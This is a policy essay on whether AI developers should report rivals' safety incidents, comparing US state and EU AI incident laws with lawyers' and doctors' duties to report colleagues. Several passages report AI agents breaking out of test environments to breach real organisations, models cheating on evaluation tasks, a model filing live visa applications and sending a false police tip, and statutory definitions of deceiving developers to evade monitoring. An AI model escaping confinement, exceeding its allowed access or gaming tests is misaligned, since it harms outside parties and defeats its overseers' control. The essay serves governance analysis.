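# Reporting other AI developers' safety incidents: rivalry, gaming, retaliation and recusal

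## What peer incident reporting is and what AI law now requires

Incident reporting means telling an authority, or another body that can act, about an event in which a technology caused or nearly caused harm. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report certain failures of their own models to a state office, and the European Union has comparable rules. Under peer incident reporting, a developer, or someone who works for one, would report an unsafe incident at a different developer. Law and medicine have long had duties of this kind, but none of these AI laws includes one.

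The main difficulty with peer reporting is that the company filing a report competes with the company it reports. It may profit from a false report, and it may have its own reasons not to file a true one.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that its developer had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Its own definition includes near misses, because it counts any event that harmed someone or could have done so. A model that leaves its test environment and touches nothing outside has crossed a limit but hurt nobody, so a law would cover the event only if it defined incidents by crossed limits rather than by harm.

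A self-report is a developer's report about its own system. A peer report comes from another developer or from someone working for that other developer. The reporter is whoever files the report, and the reported developer is the company whose incident it describes. The receiving body is the agency or organisation that receives reports and decides what to do about them.

### Other people who report incidents

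Employees, victims and evaluators also bring incidents to light, and each of them knows something that a competitor usually does not.

An employee who reports their own employer is a whistleblower. They have inside knowledge of the events and depend on the reported company for their pay. The California and Illinois laws forbid developers from retaliating against certain employees who report. If the same employee reported a rival company, that would be a peer report.

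A victim's disclosure comes from the person or organisation that the system harmed. Victims know the damage well but may not know whose model caused it.

Evaluators are organisations that test models, often under an arrangement with the developer. They see a model's behaviour directly, but only within their own tests. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reported in 2026 that AI models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), cites this finding.

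A competitor has none of this access by default. It might still learn of an incident because it shares a supplier with the reported developer, has hired that developer's former staff, or has found the developer's agents on its own systems. In that last case, its report deserves more weight because it is a victim, but also more suspicion because it is a competitor.

### How outsiders learned of incidents in 2026

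Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that it had detected a significant security breach carried out from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, and OpenAI had been using them in an internal evaluation of offensive cyber capabilities. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to July 11–13 and OpenAI's discovery of its agents' likely role to July 20.

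The victim went public four days before OpenAI connected the breach with its own test. A duty to self-report could not have made OpenAI report during those four days, because a developer can only report what it has noticed. A duty on competitors to report would not have helped either, unless one of them could tell whose agents were involved.

The AI incident laws bind the developer of the model involved, so Hugging Face had no duty under any of them. OpenAI might have had to report to California or the EU, since the New York and Illinois laws had passed but not yet taken effect. California's statute was in force, but state officials said the incident did not meet its threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. According to the same brief, OpenAI did notify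 the EU authorities.

The Irregular case shows a different gap. Irregular runs security tests on AI models for their developers. In May 2026, during its tests, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real systems outside the test environment. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, about two months later. The four companies then disclosed the break-ins separately over about seven weeks, according to Constantin's (2026) reconstruction, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations on July 30, according to Anadolu Agency. Google was the last to disclose. Bloomberg reported on September 18 that the company had confirmed three break-ins by its Gemini model.

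From late July, each developer knew about its own model, while Irregular knew about all four. News readers saw what looked like a string of unrelated escapes until *The Next Web* tied three of the cases to one vendor in August and Irregular confirmed in September that all four belonged to the same issue. Constantin points out that four laboratories losing control of four models would be alarming news about what models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is mostly a problem with a supplier. Anyone judging the risk from the first announcement alone would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion.

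No AI incident law required Irregular to tell a government what it had found, or to tell one client about another's case. Any obligation it had would have come from its contracts or from general law. A duty on the four developers to report each other might not have revealed the pattern sooner, because the company that knew about all the cases was their common supplier.

Two further cases became public in October. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, in May and August, when it should have been filling out a practice form. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detection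 and reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts both cases.

In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything; once it knew, it told the police within weeks at most. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident shortens only the time between discovery and reporting. Reports from outsiders are valuable mainly because they can help the developer discover the incident sooner. But competitors have so far played little visible part in this. When GovAI listed how the public heard of recent incidents, it named independent research, disclosures by AI firms, companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators, but not developers reporting their rivals.

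### The duties that exist

California was the first of the three states to act, with *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53) in 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to meet them.

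| Regime | Applies from | Report goes to | Usual deadline | Deadline runs from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief that it did |
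| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| EU, AI Act and Code | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | AI Office | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness, for the 2-day limit |

All three states set a shorter deadline for urgent incidents. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

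The state laws cover "frontier models", meaning models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer and must report. Frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million count as "large" and have further duties. In New York and Illinois, only large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for a later one.

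The reports contain little detail. The state reporting forms must include fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public, including competitors, will see only anonymised and aggregated accounts, which the state offices must produce yearly from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are sound reasons for this, including trade secrets and security, but a developer may never learn from these channels that a rival has already had the failure it is about to have.

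### Why the Hugging Face breach arguably did not count

The three states use the same definition of a reportable event, which they call a "critical safety incident". It has four categories:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), alters them or removes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
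- a developer loses control of a frontier model and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation meant to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The breach plainly falls outside the two categories that require death or injury. It was also far too small to count as a catastrophic risk. The statutes expressly include this kind of conduct, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if the risk could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident.

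That leaves deception, which Arnold and Llerena analyze element by element. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to finish its evaluation with stolen information, or they may have used every means available to solve the task without hiding anything. Public accounts did not establish which. The evaluation exception is less of an obstacle, because OpenAI designed the exercise to test cyber capabilities in a controlled environment, not to attack a real company. The hardest element to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries, which Arnold and Llerena consider far from the mass casualties the statutes address. They conclude that coverage is uncertain at every step, but California's officials decided there was no duty to report.

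Legislators chose this narrow scope. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. In New York, an earlier State Senate bill defined a "safety incident" by whether it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That definition might well have covered a case like this one, but the final act adopted California's.

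Arnold and Llerena's central objection is that the statutes make reporting depend on conclusions that reports are meant to produce. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an incident points to a larger risk, until someone has investigated. The objection seems right, and it is stronger for peer reports than for self-reports, because a developer can at least search its own logs for signs of deception and a competitor cannot. The other categories involve deaths, injuries or enormous losses, which the authorities would usually hear about without a competitor's help. If a legislature extended the present duty to other developers' incidents without changing the definition, competitors would have very little to report.

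LawAI's commentary and GovAI's brief both recommend wider duties, with different emphases. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They list unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and cyber operations, and failures of safety or security. They also want more information about models that developers use internally before release, because the most capable models are used internally first and may run with fewer safeguards. To limit the burden, they would accept slower, periodic reports for many events, including the Hugging Face breach, and let companies anonymise and aggregate some of what they file.

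GovAI puts more weight on what happens after a report. It recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, followed by independent investigation of the serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix what went wrong. Someone would then check that they had carried out the plans and that the lessons had reached the rest of the industry. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI also suggests trying safe harbours, rules that shield a reporter from liability if stated conditions are met. It also recommends more reliable attribution of AI agents to those who run them, which bears directly on peer reporting. Hugging Face could describe the attack on July 16, but the attacker's identity came from OpenAI on July 21. Until outsiders can identify the responsible developer themselves, many true reports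 about a rival will have to omit its name, and reports that do name a rival will sometimes name the wrong one.

### The European rules

The EU's duty falls on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models on its market. Its deadlines depend on the kind of harm, and some are shorter than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow, while others are longer. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it, even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was involved. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code also covers serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property and the environment.

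Developers may decline to sign the Code and show compliance with the AI Act by other means. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a one-year grace period before the Commission could enforce them. The Hugging Face breach fell in the last weeks of that period. The breach was too small to meet California's definition, but news of it still reached a European regulator. This is some evidence that the choice of threshold, more than any reluctance by the developer, determined who was officially informed.

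The Commission has also tried to make reporting less risky for companies. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cites its position that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm adds that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. The assurance suits a company reporting its own incident, but a company reporting a peer's incident is accusing another developer rather than admitting anything itself. GovAI criticizes the European regime for requiring neither an independent external investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

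### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

In October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force demanded that developers immediately report incidents with their models and repair any damage, as Hoefer recounts. At its first formal meeting some days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to work out how laboratories should alert federal officials to breaches and similar events. Congress has not written the demand into a statute. Like the state laws, the demand concerns developers' own models.

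The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. The guidance defines an incident much more broadly than the state laws do. According to Hoefer, a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the policies, controls or security measures that its operator put in place to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The incident need not harm anyone outside the developer. The definition excludes events in which an adversary directed the agent's actions, for instance by planting instructions in material that the agent reads.

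The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Developers can share information on both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The guidance recommends that they preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before they restart the system.

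The Hugging Face breach seems to fit this definition clearly. The agents acted without express human instruction, as far as anyone has reported, and they defeated the confinement that OpenAI had built for them. The visa applications also fit. As of late 2026, the widest American definition of an AI incident is in a non-binding document, and the binding definitions are so narrow that they probably exclude the year's best-known incident.

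A candid incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer raises the problem that these details would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. A competitor with access to the report would also find them useful. The problem will grow if the federal process becomes compulsory.

### What a competitor can do under the present laws

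All three state statutes limit a frontier developer's reporting duty, in the same words, to critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". They do not require a developer to report a disaster it learns of at a rival. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information privately on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear.

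A developer may still report a rival voluntarily. Each state must set up a reporting mechanism open to frontier developers and the public, and the text does not limit developers to reporting their own incidents. The receiving body "shall" review reports from frontier developers and "may" review reports from the public. Read literally, this makes the duty to review depend on who files the report rather than whose model it concerns, which the drafters may not have intended. The state would then have to review one large laboratory's report about another, but could leave a report from Hugging Face unread if Hugging Face had trained no frontier model. The wording also allows a narrower reading, which a court or agency might well adopt, in which the duty covers only the self-reports that the statute requires.

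The literal reading would give competitors a privileged reporting channel with few conditions. The statutes forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only about risk from their own models. New York's office has broad power to make rules, including further reporting requirements, and could use it to specify how it will handle reports about other companies. For now, the reporting sections of the three laws do not require a developer to disclose that it competes with the company it is reporting or to explain how it learned of the incident.

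## The duty to report a colleague in law and medicine

The AI incident laws allow a developer to stay silent about a competitor's failures. Lawyers in nearly every American state and health practitioners in Australia, however, must report a colleague's misconduct to a regulator if it is serious enough.

### Model Rule 8.3

The American Bar Association (ABA) included a reporting duty in its first ethics code in 1908. *The Lawyer's Duty To Report Another Lawyer's Unethical Violations* (Rotunda, 1988) traces how that vague exhortation became a disciplinary requirement in the ABA's 1969 code. The current version is Rule 8.3 of the Model Rules, which replaced that code in 1983. It binds lawyers only in states that have adopted it, and according to *Reputation and the Rules*, a law journal article, the state versions range from a weak suggestion to an absolute command.

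Under the model text, a lawyer who knows that another lawyer has broken the rules of professional conduct must report it if the violation raises "a substantial question" about the other lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness to practise. The duty excludes minor breaches, whereas the 1969 code covered violations of almost any disciplinary rule.

The lawyer must have actual knowledge of the misconduct, according to *Should it be an ethical obligation to report other lawyers* in the *ABA Journal*. A disciplinary authority can infer that knowledge from the circumstances, so a lawyer cannot avoid the duty merely by denying it. Colorado Legal Ethics (2015), a blog, recommends the test that the Illinois Supreme Court adopted in *Skolnick v. Altheimer & Gray* (2000), which requires more than suspicion but less than absolute certainty. In that case, a lawyer named Kass held documents about another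 lawyer, Kenneth Skolnick, under a protective order. The court read the documents and decided that Kass could reasonably infer misconduct.

The main exception protects clients. A lawyer cannot report information that a client insists on keeping confidential, though Cognella's *Reporting Obligation* notes that the lawyer may encourage the client to agree if disclosure would not substantially prejudice the client. Many states also exempt what a lawyer learns while taking part in an approved assistance programme for lawyers with problems such as addiction. The version of the rule published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch has both exceptions. According to its official comments, a violation that looks isolated is worth reporting because it may be part of a pattern that only an investigation can uncover.

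A lawyer who breaks the rule risks professional discipline, up to losing the licence to practise. For most of the twentieth century this risk was very small. Rotunda found it virtually unheard of for a court to discipline a lawyer only for failing to report another. When the charge did appear, the authorities had added it to charges for other violations.

### In re Himmel

The exception came from Illinois. In October 1978, Tammy Forsberg hired a lawyer named John R. Casey after a motorcycle accident. Casey negotiated a $35,000 settlement and kept the money, two-thirds of which belonged to her. Forsberg tried several times to collect her share and then hired James Himmel, who agreed to take no fee until she had recovered all $23,233.34. Himmel got Casey to promise her $75,000 in return for her agreement not to start any criminal, civil or disciplinary action against him. Casey did not pay.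 Himmel sued and won a $100,000 judgment, but Forsberg collected only $15,400, so Himmel earned nothing.

Himmel did not report Casey, because Forsberg had told him to take no other action. She wanted her money back, and Rotunda suggests she may have worried that a report would make it harder to collect from Casey. In January 1986 the administrator of the state's Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC) charged Himmel only with failing to report. The Supreme Court of Illinois suspended him for one year in *In re James H. Himmel* (1988).

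The court held that a client's request does not excuse a lawyer's silence, according to Illinois Issues (1988), a public affairs magazine. It also rejected Himmel's claim of privilege, because Forsberg had discussed the matter with him in front of other people and had agreed that he should contact the insurer. Although Himmel had served his own client rather well, the court chose a harsher penalty than anyone had suggested earlier in the proceedings. It reasoned that his silence might have hindered the investigation of Casey, and that a report might have stopped Casey from taking other clients' money.

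The result depended heavily on the wording of the Illinois rule, which then covered "unprivileged knowledge" of certain crimes and dishonest acts. The Model Rule exempts everything that a lawyer's general duty of confidentiality protects, which is much more than attorney-client privilege covers. In a state that had adopted the Model Rule's wording, Forsberg's instruction might well have settled the case in Himmel's favour.

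### What happened to reports in Illinois

In the 20 years after *Himmel*, ARDC received 10,310 misconduct reports from members of the profession, about 515 a year. That count includes no years before the decision, so it doesn't show how much the decision increased reporting. Charges of all kinds against Illinois lawyers rose 17 percent in 1989 and another 11 percent in 1990, but the state's legal profession was also responding to a corruption scandal in the Chicago courts, and these totals don't cleanly separate the two effects.

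Reporting has become routine in Illinois, but it has not kept growing. ARDC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts 7,909 reports by lawyers from 2010 to 2025, an average of 494 a year. The number peaked at 651 in 2012, fell to 322 in 2021 and was 416 in 2025. Because the state had more lawyers by 2025, the rate fell from about 5.7 reports per thousand registered lawyers in 2010 to about 4.3 in 2025.

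Lawyers' reports about other lawyers are unusually useful to the commission. Over the 16 years, they made up 9.5 percent of grievances in an average year but 38.4 percent of the grievances that led to formal complaints. About 9 percent of lawyers' reports ended in a formal complaint, compared with roughly 2 percent of other grievances. Some of that gap exists because lawyers are required to report only serious misconduct, while a client may complain about an unreturned phone call. Lawyers also know what evidence the commission needs. Even so, an authority with limited staff would have good reason to read a peer's report early.

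Lawyers are still rarely penalized for failing to report a colleague. Illinois made the duty famous, but ARDC's list of the kinds of misconduct alleged in the 48 disciplinary complaints filed before its Hearing Board in 2025 does not include failure to report another lawyer.

### Australia's mandatory notifications

Australia has required every registered health practitioner to report colleagues since July 1, 2010, under the Health Practitioner Regulation National Law. The duty also applies to employers and education providers. Reports go to the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra), although New South Wales investigates its own cases. *Mandatory notifications*, from the New South Wales Health Professional Councils Authority (HPCA), lists four kinds of conduct that trigger the duty: practising with an impairment that puts the public at risk, practising while intoxicated,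 departing significantly from accepted professional standards, and sexual misconduct.

An Australian practitioner must report a colleague once they form a reasonable belief, a lower threshold than the actual knowledge Rule 8.3 requires. The Australian duty also covers more failures of ordinary competence, because badly substandard care is reportable even if the colleague is honest.

The law is less strict when the concern is a colleague's health. *Health Impairment Notifications About Doctors to the Australian Medical Regulator, 2012–2022* (Bismark, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current thresholds. An ordinary colleague must report an impairment that creates a risk of substantial harm to the public. A practitioner who is treating the impaired doctor must report only a substantial risk of harm, which Ahpra's *Resources* page describes as a very high threshold that practitioners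 will probably meet infrequently. The threshold for reporting sexual misconduct is lower. Nobody has to report an impairment that treatment, sick leave, supervision or other controls already manage effectively.

Western Australia exempts treating practitioners altogether. Across Australia, the law also exempts practitioners giving legal advice, providing indemnity insurance or carrying out certain quality assurance work. Anyone who notifies in good faith is protected from liability, whether or not the law required the notification.

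Under the National Law, a practitioner who fails to make a required notification does not commit a criminal offence but can face disciplinary action. If an employer fails to notify, Ahpra must report the failure to the responsible health minister, who must pass the report to a body such as the employer's licensing authority.

HealthTimes, a trade publication, reported that only 11 percent of the 15,858 notifications the Australian regulators received in 2018/19 were mandatory.

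### How many people comply

The best-known survey comes from the United States, where many states require doctors to report impaired colleagues. DesRoches, Rao and colleagues randomly sampled 500 doctors from each of seven specialties for *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (2010). Of the 2,938 eligible doctors, 1,891 (64.4 percent) responded.

Of the doctors surveyed, 17 percent (309) said that in the previous three years they had direct personal knowledge of an impaired or incompetent colleague in their own hospital, group or practice. Of those, 67 percent had reported the colleague in the most recent case. The rest had not, although 64 percent of all respondents completely agreed that doctors should report every such colleague.

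The rate of reporting to an outside regulator is probably lower than 67 percent, because doctors were describing their own behaviour and the question also counted reports to their own hospital or clinic. The survey does not compare states with a reporting duty to states without one, so it cannot show how a duty affects reporting.

Reporting varied widely by workplace. About three-quarters of doctors in hospitals and universities who knew of such a colleague reported, compared with 44 percent in solo or two-person practices, though the second figure is based on only 63 doctors. One possible reason is that a hospital doctor can go to a committee or department head with authority over both people, while a doctor in a two-person practice may have to report their only partner to a stranger. Like doctors in small practices, rival AI developers have no shared employer to which one could quietly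 report the other.

The doctors gave these reasons for not having reported a colleague at least once in the three years:

| Reason | Share of the 309 doctors who knew |
|---|---|
| Someone else was taking care of the problem | 19% |
| Nothing would happen as a result | 15% |
| Fear of retribution | 12% |
| It was not their responsibility | 10% |
| The colleague would be punished excessively | 9% |
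| They did not know how to report | 8% |
| It could easily happen to them | 8% |

American Medical News (2010) presented these figures as percentages of the doctors who stayed silent, but the base also includes doctors who had reported. This error makes each reason look rarer among silent doctors than it was. If every doctor who thought someone else was handling the problem had stayed silent in the latest case, they would make up more than half of the silent group.

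Later surveys are consistent with this picture. Four in five doctors told Medscape, a medical news site, that they would report an impaired colleague (Reese 2018, *Would You Report an Impaired Physician?*). Doctors apparently report less often than they say they would, although the earlier survey asked different doctors different questions. *Dealing with professional misconduct by colleagues in home care* found that about half of Dutch home-care nurses considered it difficult or very difficult to report a suspicion of substance abuse or fraud, while 35 percent said the same about substandard care.

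The 2026 study by Bismark and colleagues uses regulatory records instead of recollection. It follows 112,677 Australian doctors outside New South Wales from July 2012 to June 2022 and covers only notifications about health, not misconduct or poor performance. The 1,732 health notifications concerned 1,258 doctors, or 1.1 percent of the total. Substance use accounted for 38 percent and mental illness for 33 percent.

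| Source of the notification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health practitioner not treating the doctor | 456 | 26.3% |
| Patient or patient's representative | 273 | 15.8% |
| Employer | 256 | 14.8% |
| The doctor | 247 | 14.3% |
| Treating practitioner | 166 | 9.6% |
| Other, such as police | 334 | 19.3% |

Only 536 of the notifications were mandatory. Employers and other practitioners, who are legally required to report in some cases, filed 878, so at least 342 of theirs were voluntary.

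The regulator took no further action in 60.6 percent of the cases it decided. Bismark and colleagues explain that this category includes doctors whose illness had resolved or was under control, as well as claims the regulator could not substantiate, so the figure does not measure how many reports were false. In 21.5 percent of decided cases, the regulator or a tribunal restricted the doctor's practice or removed the doctor from it.

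No one knows how many impaired doctors go unreported. American estimates suggest that about 3 percent of doctors each year have a condition severe enough to cause impairment, far above the Australian rate of notification. The gap overstates non-compliance, because the law does not require a report about an impaired doctor who is on sick leave and therefore endangers nobody. Bismark and colleagues still think it unlikely that regulators learn of every impaired doctor, which seems a safe conclusion.

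### Whether a duty protects the reporter

One argument for compulsory reporting is that it helps the person who reports, who can tell colleagues that the law left no choice. The argument has five steps:

1. People who report a colleague expect to pay for it in lost friendships, referrals or work.
2. They pay partly because others see the report as a choice, and therefore as disloyal or self-serving.
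3. When the law requires the report, others will blame the law instead of the reporter.
4. Reporting therefore costs less under a duty than it would without one.
5. Because silence now carries a penalty as well, more people who know of misconduct will report it.

The survey evidence supports fear of payback as one of several reasons doctors don't report. Thirty-six of the 309 doctors cited fear of retribution. If a duty removed this fear completely and all 36 then reported, the share who reported would rise from about 67 percent to at most 78 percent. This ceiling is rough because some of the doctors already practised in states with a duty, and embarrassment or loyalty may deter people who would not call their worry "retribution". The most common reason was that someone else was dealing with the problem. A duty gives doctors an excuse for reporting, but that does not help those who see no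 need to report. It might help them in a different way, by making each person who knows of the problem responsible for telling the regulator.

Colleagues are more likely to blame the law, rather than the person who reports, when the law leaves that person little room for judgement. A lawyer has to decide whether a violation raises a substantial question about another lawyer's fitness. An Australian doctor has to weigh the risk to the public and decide whether the treatment a colleague is receiving controls it. In both cases, the reported colleague can argue that a fair-minded person would have seen no duty to report. Reporters could say much more convincingly that the law left them no choice if it named a specific event that triggers a report.

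The argument also needs a believable penalty for silence. Since *Himmel*, an Illinois lawyer explaining why a report was necessary can point to a lawyer who was suspended for staying silent. The argument is less convincing where the authorities almost never enforce the duty, because other lawyers will know that.

Australia's good-faith rule covers voluntary notifications, so a legislature that mainly wants to spare reporters a lawsuit could grant immunity without imposing a duty to report. But immunity will not stop colleagues from shunning a reporter or an employer from finding a pretext for dismissal. The no-choice argument is strongest for shunning, which no statute can easily forbid. The surveys above do not measure whether colleagues treat compelled reporters more kindly than voluntary ones, and I do not know of a study that does.

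### Avoiding knowledge and avoiding help

People can also respond to a duty by making sure it never applies to them. A lawyer who suspects a colleague of theft and asks no further questions may never acquire the actual knowledge that triggers the duty to report under Rule 8.3. The *Skolnick* test makes this harder, because a lawyer who holds damning documents cannot claim ignorance. Australia's reasonable-belief standard makes it harder still, but neither standard requires a lawyer to investigate.

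Surveys are poorly suited to detecting this behaviour. DesRoches and colleagues asked about reporting only among doctors who said they had direct personal knowledge of an impaired or incompetent colleague. A doctor who had deliberately avoided finding out would have answered no and been counted among the other 83 percent. The reporting rate among doctors who know could therefore be high even if many others avoid finding out.

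The worry that a duty to report deters people from seeking help has had more influence on the law. If a doctor's psychiatrist must report a dangerous illness, an ill doctor may avoid seeing one, which leaves patients worse off than if there were no duty. On March 1, 2020, Australia raised the threshold for reports by treating practitioners, and Ahpra's *Mandatory notifications* page gives the aim as letting practitioners seek help without fearing a report. The exception for lawyers' assistance programmes has the same purpose. The official comment to Maryland's version, *Md. R. Att'y 19-308.3*, warns that without the exception lawyers may hesitate to seek help and so harm their clients and their own careers.

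Lawmakers acted here more on a plausible fear than on measured effects. Bismark and colleagues report a concern among doctors that regulatory involvement deters treatment, delays recovery or even contributes to suicide. But their records cover only notifications, so they omit doctors who avoided treatment and were never reported. The fear has some basis, since about one in five decided cases ended in restrictions or removal from practice. It is a good reason to treat people who were approached for help differently from people who only saw what happened.

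### When the duty falls on a company

Most of these rules assume that one person knows something about another. At an AI company, an engineer may recognise a rival's agent in the server logs, or a security manager may hear of a breach from a shared supplier, while the executives know nothing. A law has to specify whose knowledge triggers the duty to report. If only senior executives' knowledge counts, staff have a reason to keep bad news about other companies from them. If any employee's knowledge is enough, the company can break the law before anyone responsible for compliance has heard of the incident.

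Australia's duty on employers is the nearest precedent in these two systems because it requires an organisation to decide. Ahpra's *Mandatory reporting and managing concerns about registered health practitioners* tells employers to determine whether to handle a concern internally or take it to the regulator. But an employer has personnel files, witnesses and authority over the practitioner, none of which an AI developer has at a competitor.

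Illinois has a simpler rule for banks, which must notify ARDC whenever a lawyer's client trust account is overdrawn. The bank does not have to judge whether the lawyer is dishonest, and nobody is likely to take the notice as a personal attack. However, the rule brings in many harmless cases. ARDC has opened 3,822 overdraft investigations since 2012, and only 60, or 1.6 percent, led to formal discipline. Most overdrafts come from bookkeeping mistakes, and the lawyer can often close the matter by showing that the problem is fixed. A similar rule might require AI companies to report when another developer's agent gains unauthorised access to their systems. They would not have to judge the rival's model or its safeguards.

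Confidentiality also serves a different purpose in law than in AI development. A lawyer's duty of confidence protects a client who needs legal help, though the *Himmel* court would not let a client's wishes override the duty to report. An AI company's secrets may belong to its customers, its suppliers or the rival itself, and are often covered by a contract that both companies wrote for commercial reasons. In a reporting law, an exemption for legal advice would be easier to defend than one for everything covered by a confidentiality agreement. Developers could use the broader exemption to avoid reporting by signing such agreements, much as Casey tried to buy a promise that nobody would report him.

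It is hard to decide whether outside testers should have a duty to report. The medical rules suggest exempting people who were asked to help, and a developer that expects its security tester to report every failure may commission fewer tests. But Irregular was such a contractor, and only it knew about all four developers' cases. A complete exemption would protect the relationship but lose the best-informed reporter. Australia's compromise seems more promising, because it sets a higher threshold and requires a report only when the danger to outsiders is substantial.

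The penalties differ too. Himmel could not practise law for a year, whereas the fine for a first failure to report in New York or Illinois amounts to at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer large enough to be fined. An employee who kept quiet has no professional licence to lose.

Chinmayi Sharma, writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, proposes to change this by making AI engineering a licensed profession. Engineers would need approved training and a licence to build commercial AI products, and would have to follow technical and ethical standards. Professional tribunals would investigate engineers accused of malpractice by their peers or the public. Sharma argues that a licence would give engineers grounds to refuse their employer's unsafe instructions, and that professional ties would help them share information about risks with engineers at other companies.

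Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, has considered holding software developers to a professional standard of care but doubts that it suits AI engineers, because the field is young and has no consensus on standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to professionalise, since professional institutions would push the field to agree on standards. Choi's doubt applies especially to a duty modelled on Rule 8.3, which requires a lawyer to report a colleague only if the lawyer knows that the colleague broke a rule. Engineers could hardly report one another for breaking standards that do not yet exist. But they could report that an agent had escaped its test environment, because that requires no finding of malpractice. Licensing alone would not settle what an engineer owes an employer whose confidential files contain the evidence, so a licensing law would have to specify whether reporting or confidentiality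 comes first.

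## How competition changes what a company reports

Lawyers and doctors usually gain little from reporting a colleague, but an AI developer that reports a competitor may win some of the competitor's customers. It may also prompt new rules for the whole industry, provoke a report about its own models, or lose a supplier. Competition can therefore lead a company to exaggerate one rival's incident and say nothing about another's.

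### What a report about a rival can bring

Official action against one AI developer can greatly benefit its competitors. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend the public release of its Fable model, citing cybersecurity concerns, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic reached an agreement to make the model available again with a new safeguard, which the company said would reject some harmless requests. Competitors had two weeks without Fable on the market and then faced a slightly less useful product. There is no public sign that a competitor asked for this, but companies considering whether to report a rival now know that a report could lead to a similar suspension.

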